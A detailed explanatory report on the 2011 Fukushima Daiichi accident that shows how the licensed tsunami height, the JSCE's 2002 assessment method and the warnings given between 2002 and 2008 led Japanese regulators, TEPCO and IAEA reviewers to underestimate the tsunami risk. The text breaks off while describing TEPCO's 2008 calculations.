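# How Japan's nuclear regulators and IAEA peer reviews missed the tsunami risk at Fukushima Daiichi

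## Fukushima Daiichi, its regulators and the meaning of a design basis

Fukushima Daiichi is a nuclear power station on the Pacific coast of Japan, about 220 km north of Tokyo. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) built six reactors there between 1967 and 1979. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake and the tsunami that followed caused the worst nuclear accident since Chernobyl in 1986. Fuel melted in three of the reactors, radioactive material escaped over the land and into the sea, and the government evacuated everyone within 20 km. The earthquake and tsunami killed more than 15,000 people along the coast. Investigators had attributed no deaths to the radiation by 2015, when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published its five-volume report, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*. The IAEA is an intergovernmental body in Vienna that publishes nuclear safety standards.

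The wave was more than twice as high as any tsunami TEPCO had prepared the plant to withstand. Several Japanese bodies had reviewed the plant or written the rules for such reviews, and the IAEA had sent experts to review the regulator.

### The accident

The earthquake struck at 14:46, about 180 km from the plant. Units 1, 2 and 3 were running, while units 4, 5 and 6 were down for refuelling and inspection. Sensors detected the shaking and triggered the insertion of control rods into the three running reactors, which stopped the nuclear reaction. A reactor still needs cooling after shutdown because the radioactive material in its fuel keeps decaying and giving off heat, and most of the cooling systems run on electricity or need it for their controls. The earthquake had damaged the lines and switching equipment that connected the plant to the grid, but emergency diesel generators started automatically,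 as designed. For about fifty minutes, the operators' procedures covered the situation.

The first wave arrived at 15:27 and ran up to 4 or 5 m. The breakwater, built for a tsunami of at most 5.5 m, kept it out. The second wave arrived between 15:36 and 15:37, reached 14 to 15 m and swept over the site. It wrecked the exposed seawater pumps at the shoreline, which was enough to disable most of the diesel generators because they relied on seawater for cooling. Water also flooded the reactor and turbine buildings, ruining generators, switchgear and distribution panels on the ground floor and below.

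Three of the generators were air-cooled and did not need the pumps. Two of these, serving units 2 and 4, appear to have survived the flood, but their switchgear was in a basement that filled with water, so they could not deliver power. Of the twelve generators in service that afternoon, only the air-cooled one at unit 6 kept supplying power.

Units 1 to 5 had now lost all alternating current, both from the grid and from their own generators, a condition called a station blackout. The plant's designers had allowed for a blackout of eight hours, during which batteries would supply direct current to instruments and valves. At units 1, 2 and 4 the water also reached the batteries or their connections, and the direct current was gone within 10 to 15 minutes. Operators there could no longer read the pressure or water level in the reactors, and they had no written procedure for losing both kinds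 of power. The blackout lasted more than nine days at units 1 and 2.

Unit 1 suffered core damage first. Its operators had been switching the emergency cooling system on and off to stop the reactor vessel from cooling too quickly, and the system was off when the power failed. *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (2012), a think-tank study from the Carnegie Endowment that drew on estimates by TEPCO and the regulator, puts the start of fuel damage at three or four hours after the earthquake in unit 1, about 43 hours in unit 3 and about 77 hours in unit 2. Units 2 and 3 lasted longer because steam from their reactors could drive their cooling pumps for a while. Hot fuel cladding reacted with steam to make hydrogen, and explosions damaged the buildings of units 1, 3 and 4. Units 5 and 6 escaped core damage. Unit 6 still had a working generator, which workers connected to unit 5 about 16 hours into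 the blackout, and the fuel in both units had had longer to cool before the earthquake.

Investigators have disagreed over whether the tsunami did all of this. The commission set up by the National Diet, Japan's parliament, raised the possibility that the earthquake had already caused a coolant leak or knocked out generators at unit 1. The second volume of the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* rejected this because recorded data showed the generators failing immediately after the seawater pumps did. In 2012, the Carnegie Endowment had held that nobody could settle the matter until inspectors got a much closer look at the equipment. The order of the failures is good evidence that the tsunami caused the blackout, but weaker evidence about small leaks inside a reactor building that people could barely enter.

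### Design basis and the heights at the site

No plant can withstand every conceivable event, so designers and regulators set a limit called the design basis. It is the set of events and magnitudes that a plant must withstand without losing its safety functions: controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat from the core and confining radioactive material. Anything more severe is a beyond-design-basis event, which safety systems may cope with but are not required to. At Fukushima Daiichi, the design basis covered the loss of grid power, but the second tsunami wave far exceeded it.

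For flooding from the sea, the limit is a single height, the design-basis tsunami, which is the highest tsunami the plant must withstand. Plant engineers measured this and all other heights on the site from a reference level at Onahama Port, 50 km to the south. That level is about 0.7 m below mean sea level in Tokyo Bay, a difference small enough to ignore in what follows.

| Feature | Height above the port reference level |
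|---|---|
| Design-basis tsunami in the licence | 3.122 m |
| Ground at the seawater pumps | 4 m |
| TEPCO's own estimate of the tsunami, 2009 | 6.1 m |
| Ground at the main buildings, units 1 to 4 | 10 m |
| Ground at the main buildings, units 5 and 6 | 13 m |
| Water on the site, 11 March 2011 | 14 to 15 m in many places |
| Natural ground before construction | 30 to 35 m |

The plant stood low because TEPCO removed more than 20 m of soil and rock over a large area, partly to reach firm mudstone for the foundations. A lower site also made seawater cheaper to pump, and the IAEA concluded that this was probably the main consideration, on the assumption that the sea posed no danger at 10 m. The low tsunami estimate therefore influenced the height of the site, and correcting for it later would have required walls, watertight doors or relocated equipment.

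The IAEA recommends, and many states prefer, a "dry site", where everything important to safety stands above the design-basis flood. Fukushima Daiichi met this definition under the flood level in its licence, with less than 0.9 m to spare at the pumps. Once TEPCO's own estimates rose to around 6 m, the pump area was below the expected water level, which made the plant a "wet site" in the IAEA's terms. TEPCO told IAEA experts that it had raised the pump motors in response.

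Three measurements of the 2011 wave are easy to confuse. The first is its height at the shore. The sea-level gauge did not survive, but TEPCO and the Japan Society of Civil Engineers used computer models of the flooding to estimate a height of 13.1 m just before landfall, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The second is run-up, the height above sea level that the water reaches as it climbs the land. This was 14 to 15 m, with more than 17 m in a few spots. The third is the depth of the water on the site. Around units 1 to 4, where the ground was at 10 m, it was roughly 4 to 5 m, perhaps somewhat more because the earthquake had lowered the land by about 0.66 m. Even the shore height of 13.1 m is four times the licensed figure and twice TEPCO's latest estimate before the accident.

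Part of that height came from several waves arriving at Daiichi together and reinforcing one another. At Fukushima Daini, TEPCO's other plant some 12 km down the coast, the tsunami reached only about 9 m. The Carnegie Endowment described this reinforcement as well understood and predicted in advance, but the IAEA wrote that nobody had realised it could happen. Both attributed the underestimate mainly to modellers assuming an earthquake that was too small or in the wrong place.

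Exceeding a design basis does not always lead to disaster. The earthquake that afternoon exceeded the design values for shaking at units 2, 3 and 5. At unit 2, peak east-west acceleration reached 550 gal (a gal is one centimetre per second squared), against a recently revised design value of 438. TEPCO and the IAEA judged that the shaking had no serious effect on plant safety, because Japanese designers had calculated the strength of buildings in several ways and kept the most cautious answer. Flooding offers no such margin because it has what engineers call a cliff-edge effect. Water that stays a centimetre below a doorway does no damage, but slightly higher water gets inside and reaches everything on the lower floors.

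Having so many generators helped little because duplicate equipment protects against faults that strike one machine at a time, and the flood hit pumps, generators, switchgear and batteries within minutes. This was a common-cause failure, in which a single event disables several safeguards together.

The seawater pumps were also needed to remove the heat that a reactor keeps producing after it shuts down. Engineers call the place where this heat finally goes the ultimate heat sink, which at Fukushima Daiichi was the sea. Unit 1 had a condenser that could instead boil off stored water into the air for about eight hours. Units 2 and 3 could send steam into a pool of water inside the containment, but this heated the pool. Both methods were temporary. With the seawater pumps lost, restoring electricity alone would not have restored the plant's normal means of removing heat.

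### Who was responsible for what

None of the bodies that regulated the plant in 2011 existed when the state licensed it. The Prime Minister issued the original permit on 1 December 1966, after a review by a committee of the Atomic Energy Commission. The IAEA lists the subjects of the committee's five expert groups as the reactor, the environment, earthquakes, plant performance, and accidents and emergencies. The list does not name tsunamis. The state authorised the later units by amending the same permit, and much of the site description carried over from one unit to the next.

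TEPCO, the operator and licence holder, calculated the tsunami height for the original application and produced every later estimate for the site.

The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), the regulator, was created in 2001 within the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). METI's Agency for Natural Resources and Energy was responsible for nuclear energy policy, so the same ministry both promoted and regulated nuclear power. NISA had about 370 staff working on nuclear safety in 2010. It reviewed licence applications, approved operators' safety programmes and inspected plants every quarter. But it could not issue binding regulations of its own, and it had no legal basis for ordering an operator to upgrade an existing plant to a newer standard. After the seismic design guide was revised in 2006, NISA could therefore only ask operators to reassess existing plants against it,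 a process called a "back-check". TEPCO had not finished its back-check by March 2011.

The Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC) was separate from the ministry. Legislators created it in 1978, after a radiation leak on the nuclear-powered ship *Mutsu* shook confidence in the existing arrangements. The Prime Minister appointed its five commissioners, and it had about 100 staff. The NSC wrote the guides that reviewers used and reviewed licence applications after NISA had done so, a second review that officials called the double-check. In its guides it asked for designs to take account of tsunamis but prescribed no method for calculating their height. The guides had no legal force, but the industry treated them as rules.

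The Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), founded in 2003, supplied NISA with technical expertise and carried out inspections and safety analyses. It had about 400 employees, more than NISA's own nuclear safety staff, and received 60% of NISA's budget. On 7 February 2011, a month before the accident, NISA approved ten more years of operation for unit 1 with JNES's support, after a review of how the plant was ageing.

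Two other bodies had no regulatory role but shaped the debate over tsunamis. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE), a professional association, published a method for assessing tsunamis at nuclear plants in 2002, and every Japanese nuclear utility adopted it. This gave the industry the detailed procedure that the NSC's guides lacked. The government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion studied where large earthquakes might occur, including off the coast of Fukushima. No law or regulation required operators to reassess their whole design basis when such research produced new findings.

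### What the IAEA could require

The IAEA publishes safety standards in three tiers: a short statement of fundamental principles, requirements, and guides that recommend ways of meeting the requirements. Under the requirements in force before the accident, an operator had to assess the potential for tsunamis at its site, using prehistoric as well as historical evidence, and design the plant accordingly. Under the agency's statute, however, the standards bind the IAEA in its own activities and bind a member state only in activities covered by an agreement with the IAEA for some form of assistance. Many governments copy the standards into their national law, but Japan wrote its own rules, which the IAEA described as adapted to the country's situation and traditions.

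The agency therefore had no authority to revise a Japanese licence, order a higher seawall or close a plant. Its influence came through advice, including peer reviews, in which foreign experts visit at a government's invitation and compare the country's practice with IAEA standards. One such team reviewed NISA in 2007. This history affects how to read the 2015 volumes, because the IAEA's experts measured Japanese practice against the agency's own standards, and the agency was among the bodies that had reviewed Japanese regulation before the accident.

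In March 2011 the plant's licence still gave the tsunami height as 3.122 m, the figure set in 1966. TEPCO had since adopted higher figures for its own purposes, though even the newest was far below the height of the tsunami that struck. NISA neither put the first of the higher figures, from 2002, into the licence nor reviewed the analysis behind it, as the Carnegie Endowment pointed out. Japan had a regulator, a commission to check the regulator's work, a technical organisation to support it and foreign experts who came to review it, but none of them got the licensed figure corrected.

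## How the design-basis tsunami height was calculated

The tsunami height in the plant's licence, 3.122 m, came from a tide gauge at Onahama Port. The gauge recorded it on 24 May 1960, after a magnitude 9.5 earthquake off Chile, the strongest on record, sent a tsunami across the Pacific. TEPCO adopted the reading for its site up the coast, and the state licensed all six units on that basis between 1966 and 1972.

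Japanese utilities generally worked from historical records at the time, because engineers only began to simulate tsunamis by computer in the mid-1970s. The earthquake data in TEPCO's permit for Fukushima went back only to 1611, and the permit described the prefecture as one of the least earthquake-prone in Japan. Known tsunamis on this coast had reached a few metres, while Iwate and Miyagi, the prefectures to the north, had seen up to 38 m. The IAEA attributed part of the contrast to the shape of the coast, since the V-shaped inlets of the north funnel waves upward and Fukushima's shoreline is nearly straight. The rest came from where earthquakes had struck. There was no record of a large one off Fukushima along the Japan Trench, the deep furrow in the sea floor where the Pacific plate slides under Japan. TEPCO's figure was safe only if the fault there does not produce large earthquakes,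 but the gap in the record could also mean that it produces them less often than once in 400 years.

The 3.122 m figure was low even as a measure of the 1960 tsunami. The tsunami had contributed 2.2 m and the tide at that hour had contributed the rest. For later units at Fukushima Daini, TEPCO added the same 2.2 m to the average high tide and got 3.69 to 3.705 m. It did not change the Daiichi figure, although the seawater pumps there stood on ground at 4 m and the correction would have removed more than half of the margin. The permit also recorded a 7.94 m wave that had passed near the site during a typhoon in 1965. TEPCO relied on its breakwaters to keep the water in the harbour below 4 m.

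TEPCO did not recalculate the tsunami height for 36 years.

### The method of 2002

In 1993 a tsunami struck the island of Okushiri, off Hokkaido. Five years later, seven government ministries and agencies published guidance telling local planners to prepare for the largest conceivable tsunami as well as those in the historical record. In a statement after the 2011 accident, the Japan Society of Civil Engineers said it had based its own method on this principle, and that nobody in the world had such a systematic method at the time.

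The Tsunami Evaluation Subcommittee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers set out the method in February 2002 in *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan*. Engineers were to compute many possible tsunamis, which the subcommittee called scenario tsunamis, and design the plant for the highest.

1. Test the computer model against history. The engineer picks the past tsunamis that affected the site most, represents each earthquake as a rectangular fault, computes the wave heights along the coast and compares them with the heights people recorded. Two statistics measure the fit. The first, K, is the geometric mean of the ratios of recorded to computed height, and should lie between 0.95 and 1.05. The second, κ, is the spread of those ratios and should be below 1.45, which means roughly that most recorded heights fall within a factor of 1.45 of the computed ones.
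2. Divide the plate boundary into source regions and give each one the largest earthquake known to have happened there. Along the Japan Trench and its northern continuation, the southern Kurile Trench, the subcommittee drew eight regions.
3. Describe a standard fault for each region by its position, length, width, depth, orientation and slip, which is the distance the two sides move past each other.
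4. Vary the uncertain parameters within a reasonable range. These include the fault's position, the depth of its upper edge, its compass direction, its tilt and the direction of slip. The engineer varies the most influential parameters first, then takes the worst result and varies the lesser ones around it.
5. Simulate a tsunami for every combination. The sea surface starts with the same bumps and hollows as the displaced sea floor, and the computer follows the waves over the mapped seabed to the plant. The engineer keeps the highest water level at the site, and also the lowest, because the cooling pumps must still reach the water when the sea draws back.
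6. Add the average high tide to the highest level and the average low tide to the lowest.
7. Confirm that the answer exceeds every recorded and computed historical tsunami at the site, and that the scenario tsunamis together exceed the records from the neighbouring coast.

TEPCO ran 145 of these simulations for Fukushima Daiichi in 2002. The highest water level came from an earthquake in region 7, off the Fukushima coast, where a magnitude 7.9 earthquake had struck in 1938. TEPCO raised the magnitude to 8 and calculated a water level of 5.7 m. The lowest level, 3.6 m below the reference, came from a repeat of the Chile earthquake. Since 5.7 m was below the 10 m ground where the main buildings stood, TEPCO told the IAEA that allowing for run-up made no significant difference.

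In 2007 TEPCO checked the plant against the tsunamis that Ibaraki and Fukushima prefectures had adopted for their disaster plans, and got heights of 4.7 m and about 5 m. Both were lower than its own figure, so it changed nothing. In 2009 it repeated its 2002 calculation with newer measurements of the seabed, the land and the tides, and the result rose by 0.4 m to 6.1 m. TEPCO had assumed the same earthquakes as before, so the increase came from the newer measurements and gave it no new information about what might happen at the trench.

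### The source that was missing

The error occurred at step 2. Region 7 lay off Fukushima, but none of the eight regions included the section of the trench directly facing the plant, so anyone who kept to the standard sources would not have simulated an earthquake there.

Under the standard sources, an earthquake like the 1896 Meiji Sanriku earthquake could happen off Iwate, more than 100 km north of Fukushima, but not off Fukushima itself. The subcommittee's fault for the 1896 earthquake was 210 km long and 50 km wide, with 9.7 m of slip. Its fault for region 7 was 100 km long and 60 km wide, with 2.3 m of slip. More slip generally lifts the sea floor, and the water above it, further. Magnitude is calculated from the seismic moment, M₀ = μLWD, where L is the length of the fault, W its width, D the slip and μ the stiffness of the rock. The formula is log₁₀ M₀ = 1.5 Mw + 9.1, with M₀ in newton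 metres, so one extra unit of magnitude means about 32 times the moment.

The subcommittee started from a map of Japan's earthquake zones, edited by Hagiwara in 1991, in which the largest historical earthquake in each zone was also the largest expected. It observed that earthquakes of a given size and type had not occurred throughout each of these large zones, so it allowed engineers to confine a source to a smaller area based on where past earthquakes had occurred. This made the method follow the historical record more closely but left it less able to account for earthquakes missing from that record. The subcommittee also wrote that along the Pacific coasts, where earthquakes recur, the largest one in each region "would have already occurred". This was a strong claim to base on a few centuries of documents, particularly as the subcommittee treated run-up heights from before 1896 as doubtful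 data that needed close examination.

The second restriction was that the subcommittee treated the regions of the Japan Trench as separate faults. Along the Nankai Trough, off south-western Japan, it let engineers combine neighbouring segments into one rupture, and its table listed the 1707 earthquake as a reference for all four segments. For the Japan Trench, where it had no such precedent, it assigned one historical earthquake to each region. The March 2011 rupture measured about 500 km by 200 km, according to the preface to the Japan Society of Civil Engineers' revised *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan 2016* (2016). Its area was therefore about 100,000 square kilometres, compared with 6,000 for the subcommittee's fault in region 7.

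Varying the parameters could not repair either restriction, and a little notation makes the reason plain. Let S be the list of source earthquakes, Θ(s) the range of settings the engineer tries for source s, and h(s, θ) the water level at the plant for one source and one setting. The design height is then

H = tide + the largest h(s, θ) over all s in S and all θ in Θ(s).

Trying more settings enlarges Θ(s) only for the sources already on the list, so H is still limited to the height those sources can produce. TEPCO could have run 1,450 simulations instead of 145 and still not have included an earthquake at the trench off Fukushima. The engineer also did not have to vary the magnitude. The subcommittee stated that "the uncertainty of the moment magnitude is not directly considered" and relied on the other variations to cover it. Moving a fault or changing its tilt can substantially alter the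 wave at a particular harbour, but it cannot reproduce the effect of a fault with several times the slip.

In 2008 TEPCO used the same method with an earthquake like the one in 1896, placed at the trench off Fukushima, and calculated that water would reach 15.7 m on part of the site. The IAEA concluded from such trials that the method could give cautious predictions, given the right assumptions about the source. This is good evidence that the wave simulation was sound and that the fault lay in the choice of earthquakes.

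Opinions differ on who was responsible for that choice. The IAEA read the document as fixing the sources, with users applying only those it prescribed. The society said after the accident that the method does not lead directly to a water level at any site, and that users must set the earthquake source and seabed data from the latest findings. The 2002 text partly supports both readings. It called for a magnitude "equal to or greater than" the historical one and for source regions based on seismological knowledge, so an operator was free to add an earthquake. But its appendix also mapped regions with a maximum historical magnitude for each, and an operator could comply by copying these. TEPCO's 2009 recalculation used the same sources as in 2002. The society's description fits what the method allowed, but the IAEA's is closer to how TEPCO used it.

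### Margin, probability and what the method ignored

The subcommittee believed that its method included a comfortable margin. By its own comparison, the calculated heights were on average twice those of historical tsunamis. Some of its technical choices were also cautious, such as setting the magnitude of each historical earthquake high enough to reproduce the tsunami heights recorded on shore. On the Pacific side, this usually gave a larger magnitude than estimates from seismic waves.

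The protection this margin provides depends on the historical record. Doubling the recorded heights sets a demanding standard on a coast with records of very large tsunamis. The record for the Fukushima coast consisted of modest waves, so the method could double their heights and still give a result below 6 m. The lack of evidence also kept the dangerous earthquake out of the calculation. It weakened the final check as well, because the subcommittee let engineers disregard any historical tsunami that had left no recorded heights near the site, leaving few tsunamis to test the result against.

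The method was deterministic. The engineer chose a set of earthquakes and took the worst result, without estimating how often a higher tsunami might occur. A reader of the 2002 calculation could not tell whether the sea would exceed 5.7 m once in a hundred years or once in a hundred thousand. The subcommittee later developed a probabilistic method, which it published in 2011. TEPCO had tried a prototype by 2006 and found a yearly chance of between one in 100,000 and one in a million that a tsunami would exceed 10 m at Daiichi, though it did not treat this as the actual frequency.

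The method calculated only the height of the water. The subcommittee also listed currents that shift concrete caissons, scouring of the ground, and damage from floating objects as effects of a tsunami. It assumed that these effects were "less important than that of the water level", and its postscript left wave force and the movement of sand to future research. This simplification is defensible for a plant whose buildings stay dry. Once water reaches the buildings, its force and the debris it carries also threaten the plant, and the method gives engineers no figures for them.

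The subcommittee considered only tsunamis caused by movement on a fault. It left out volcanic eruptions and meteorites as too rare. It did not model underwater landslides separately, arguing that a fault model fitted to historical wave heights would already account for any landslide that had contributed to them. That argument is reasonable for repeats of past events but weak for a new one. The method also did not explicitly account for waves reinforcing one another, as they did at Daiichi in 2011.

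### Who wrote it

Nobuo Shuto chaired the subcommittee, which had about 50 people, including its secretaries. The method's references include his research on simulating tsunamis. The list of members doesn't give their employers, so it is hard to say how many worked for the industry, but at least one probably did. The list includes a Toshiaki Sakai, and a Toshiaki Sakai of TEPCO presented *Tsunami Evaluation Method for Nuclear Power Stations in Japan* (2007) to an international workshop on tsunami hazards in May 2007. That was five years after the method was published, so he may not have worked for TEPCO when it was written. The secretariat included a Hiroyoshi Tanaka and a Masafumi Matsuyama, who may well be the H. Tanaka and M. Matsuyama whose reports from the Central Research Institute of Electric Power Industry are among the method's references.

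Among the reasons for taking part, the society mentions a practitioner's interest in the figures and precautions needed to plan and design nuclear plants. A standard for a technical calculation needs people who know the plants, so their presence does not prove bias. Tsunami specialists also sat on the subcommittee, including Kenji Satake, who later helped reconstruct the great tsunami of 869. The assumption that the largest possible earthquake has already happened was in the 1991 map, before any utility engineer could have argued for it. But if the utilities' own staff had helped write the document, the utilities' adoption of it was not an independent check. NISA agreed with TEPCO that the method was adequate.

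### The same calculation at other plants

The tsunami reached three other nuclear plants on the same coast, whose operators had also used the 2002 method. They were Tohoku Electric Power's Onagawa, about 120 km north of Fukushima Daiichi, TEPCO's Fukushima Daini, and the Japan Atomic Power Company's Tokai-2, to the south in Ibaraki prefecture. The table gives the IAEA's figures in metres. Water levels at Tokai-2 are measured from mean sea level in Tokyo Bay and its ground level from a mark at Hitachi Port, so comparisons between plants are accurate to within about a metre.

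| | Fukushima Daiichi | Fukushima Daini | Onagawa | Tokai-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground at main buildings | 10 or 13 | 12 | 14.8 | 8.9 |
| Tsunami height at first licensing | 3.122 | 3.122 | 2 to 3 | none set |
| 2002 method | 5.7 | 5.2 | 13.6 | 4.88 |
| Last estimate before 2011 | 6.1 | 5.0 | 13.6 | 5.72 |
| Tsunami height, March 2011 | 13.1 | 9.1 | 13.8 | 5.4 |
| 2011 height divided by 2002 estimate | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

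The last row shows that the method came within 0.2 m of the wave at Onagawa and about half a metre of the wave at Tokai-2, but was badly wrong at the two plants on the Fukushima coast, opposite the part of the trench to which it assigned no tsunami source. The result at Onagawa was partly luck, because nobody there had calculated a magnitude 9 earthquake either. The dominant source for that plant was off Sanriku, the coast to its north, where historical earthquakes had been large enough to produce a wave of similar height.

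Onagawa was protected by its elevation rather than by its first tsunami calculation. Its 1970 permit gave an expected tsunami height of 2 to 3 m, based on a literature survey and no better founded than the figure at Daiichi. Tohoku Electric nevertheless put the main buildings at 14.8 m, about five times the upper estimate. The expected height rose to 9.1 m in 1987, when the company simulated tsunamis for unit 2, and to 13.6 m in 2002. Both heights were below the existing ground level, so the company judged that it needed no further protection. TEPCO's ground level at Daiichi also looked generous against the estimate of 3.122 m, but it was not high enough to allow for an error of more than 10 m, as Onagawa's was.

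Fukushima Daini stood on ground at 12 m, 2 m higher than units 1 to 4 at Daiichi, and the 2011 tsunami was 4 m lower there. After the 2002 calculation, TEPCO had made buildings at Daini watertight, while at Daiichi it had raised the seawater pumps, or perhaps only their motors. The water still climbed to 14.5 m on part of the Daini site, flooding it despite the higher ground.

Tokai-2's original design did not include a tsunami height. The 2002 method gave 4.88 m, and the operator decided that no work was needed. It reversed that decision in 2007, when Ibaraki prefecture published the tsunami it was using for disaster planning and the operator recalculated its own figure to match. The IAEA gives the new result as 5.72 m in a table but as 4.7 to 5 m in the text. The higher value fits better with the 7 m wall the operator then built around the room that housed the emergency seawater pumps.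 TEPCO had tested Daiichi against the same prefectural tsunami and decided that no work was needed, because the height it computed there was lower than the one it already had.

In March 2011 the sea at Tokai-2 rose to 5.4 m, about half a metre above the 2002 estimate and well below the top of the new wall. The protection was partial, and the plant lost one of its three emergency diesel generators. The other two kept running, and the operator shut the reactor down safely.

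## Warnings of a larger tsunami between 2002 and 2011

Five months after the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published its method, a government body described the earthquake that the method had left out. Further warnings followed over the next nine years, and TEPCO staff used two of them to calculate water levels at the plant.

### The long-term evaluation of July 2002

On 31 July 2002 the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion published a long-term evaluation of earthquakes off the Pacific coast, from Sanriku in the north to the Boso peninsula near Tokyo. It divided the sea floor near the land into segments, including one off Fukushima, but treated the zone along the Japan Trench as a single strip. The 1896 Meiji Sanriku earthquake had occurred in that strip. It was a tsunami earthquake, a type that raises a far larger tsunami than its shaking would suggest. The Headquarters concluded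 that a tsunami earthquake of about magnitude 8 could happen anywhere along the strip, including off Fukushima, where nobody had recorded one.

According to 失敗学会, a Japanese association that studies failures, the Headquarters also put the chance of a magnitude 8.2 earthquake somewhere along the trench at 20% within 30 years. If such earthquakes come at random with an average interval of T years, then 1 − e^(−30/T) = 0.2, so T is about 134 years. The IAEA gives the assumed rupture length as 200 km. The strip is roughly four times as long, so the part off Fukushima would rupture about once in 540 years.

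According to the IAEA, the usual practice is to protect nuclear plants against natural events as rare as once in 10,000 years. If someone at TEPCO gave the Headquarters' view only a probability q of being right, the expected rate of the earthquake off Fukushima would be q/540 a year, which is more than one in 10,000 once q exceeds about 5%. This calculation is rough and does not estimate how high the water would rise at the plant. But anyone who dismissed the earthquake as too rare had to be almost sure that the Headquarters was wrong.

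The evaluation had weaknesses. The Headquarters supplied no fault model that engineers could use to simulate the tsunami. At the request of the Cabinet Office's disaster management division, it also added a caution to the preface that data on past earthquakes were limited and that its estimates of likelihood and size contained errors. The government's Investigation Committee (2012), in *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, found that the request concerned the reliability of such evaluations across the country. The preface did not single out the claim about tsunami earthquakes.

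Seismologists were divided over that claim. Kunihiko Shimazaki, who chaired Japan's Coordinating Committee for Earthquake Prediction, told the Investigation Committee that the historical record was too short to rule out a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima. Others held to the older view that such earthquakes occur only in particular places. Shimazaki also argued that tsunami earthquakes occur where the two plates stick together weakly, so the age of the plate should not matter. He withdrew this argument after March 2011, when a large tsunami came from a place where the plates stuck firmly, but his point about the short record did not depend on it. The committee gathered these opinions after the accident, so the division may have been more or less sharp in 2002.

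### How other bodies treated the evaluation

The Japan Society of Civil Engineers left its standard list of earthquakes unchanged but took the disagreement into account in its new research on probabilities. It built a logic tree, which gives each rival hypothesis its own branch and weights the results. One branch allowed tsunami earthquakes anywhere from Sanriku to Boso, and another allowed them only in specific areas. TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources* (2011), a timeline the company issued after the accident, presents this research as the society's way of considering the Headquarters' view.

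A logic tree is a reasonable way to handle a scientific dispute, but it gives a probability, and the plant's defences were designed for a single tsunami height. TEPCO applied the society's results to Fukushima Daiichi and found that the annual chance of a tsunami exceeding the design basis was on the order of one in 10,000, which was at the usual limit for natural hazards. The result depended on the weight given to each branch of the tree. According to the Investigation Committee, TEPCO concluded that the risk of core damage was not high.

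The Central Disaster Management Council, a government body that decides which disasters public authorities must plan for, considered the evaluation more directly. Its expert panel on the northern trenches met 17 times between October 2003 and January 2006. At the second meeting the secretariat proposed planning only for areas with a record of large earthquakes and postponing a decision on areas without one. Many panel members objected that an area without a record could be due for an earthquake, and that disaster planning should be pre-emptive.

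The secretariat then suggested adding an area south of the source of a 1933 earthquake off Sanriku. A working group estimated the size of the tsunami that an earthquake there would cause, but excluded the earthquake because it judged that there was not enough scientific knowledge about whether it could happen. In its final report of 2006, the panel made it a basic policy to consider earthquakes that had actually occurred. The IAEA dates the council's rejection of a large earthquake off Fukushima to 2007, but the Investigation Committee's more detailed account of the individual meetings supports the earlier date.

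The secretariat explained that its choices created legal duties to draw up disaster plans, so it needed persuasive grounds and a reliable fault model. This is a fair reason to limit what coastal towns must prepare for, but a weaker one for nuclear plants, which must be safe against much rarer events. TEPCO nevertheless cited the council's decision among its reasons for not acting on the higher estimates it obtained later.

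### The sand left by the tsunami of 869

Geologists also found evidence in a layer of sand left by a tsunami in 869, during the Jogan era. An earthquake off north-eastern Japan had sent the water across the plain around Sendai in Miyagi prefecture. Researchers drill into the ground to find how far the layer extends, then simulate different earthquakes until one floods a similar area.

Early studies of the Jogan tsunami gave TEPCO little cause for alarm. The IAEA lists a 1990 study by Abe and colleagues, who assumed a source off Sanriku, and a 2001 study by Minoura and colleagues, who moved the source south to Miyagi and estimated a tsunami of 2 to 4 m on the Fukushima coast. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers left the Jogan tsunami out of its 2002 tsunami assessment method because information was limited and the source was uncertain. In 2006 the National Institute of Advanced Industrial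 Science and Technology and Tohoku University began surveying the sand the tsunami had deposited, first in Miyagi and then in Fukushima.

In 2008 Kenji Satake and colleagues placed the source of the 869 Jogan tsunami in an area extending from off Miyagi to off Fukushima. Satake gave TEPCO a draft of the paper before it came out in April 2009. TEPCO used two of the paper's models, one with a magnitude of 8.3 and a rupture of 100 km by 100 km, the other with a magnitude of 8.4 and a rupture of 200 km by 100 km. Satake and his colleagues did not settle on a final model because they thought more surveys were needed in Fukushima and Ibaraki.

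The sand showed that a very large tsunami had happened, and the Carnegie Endowment reported that Japanese researchers had found signs that massive tsunamis struck the region about once every thousand years. This undermined any assumption that the last 400 years had included the largest possible event. But most of the evidence came from Miyagi, and researchers were much less sure how far south the fault had broken and how high the water had been where the plant later stood.

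### The 2006 guide and the back-check

In September 2006 the NSC revised its guide on earthquake safety, which now mentioned tsunamis explicitly for the first time. Plants had to keep their safety functions during any tsunami that could reasonably be postulated in their operating life, even a rare one. The guide set no height or frequency, so it left open how rare a tsunami plants had to consider. But because the requirement covered possible tsunamis, an operator could no longer meet it simply by citing the largest one on record.

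According to the IAEA, the back-check NISA then requested covered tsunamis as events accompanying earthquakes, although NISA did not specifically ask for a new tsunami assessment in its letter. In July 2007 an earthquake exceeded the design basis of TEPCO's largest plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, on the other side of the country. The civil engineers who assessed tsunamis for Fukushima worked in the centre that TEPCO set up to restore that plant.

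TEPCO says it sent NISA its interim back-check report on unit 5 of Fukushima Daiichi in March 2008 and its reports on the other five units in June 2009, but the IAEA mentions reports on only three units by the end of 2010. None of the reports dealt with tsunamis, which TEPCO had left for the final report. The IAEA wrote that TEPCO planned to complete the tsunami evaluation by 2016, ten years after the guide was revised.

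### The calculations of 2008

The back-check raised the question of whether TEPCO's civil engineers had to include the Headquarters' tsunami earthquake. *TEPCO and its governance* (Toshihiro Okuyama, 2026) gives the best account of what followed, drawing on records that prosecutors collected in 2012 and 2013 and that became public during court cases from 2017 onwards. Around December 2007 the engineers decided to adopt the Headquarters' view. In spring 2008 Tokyo Electric Power Services, working for TEPCO, calculated that water could reach 15.7 m at Fukushima Daiichi, where units 1 to 4 stood on ground at 10 m.

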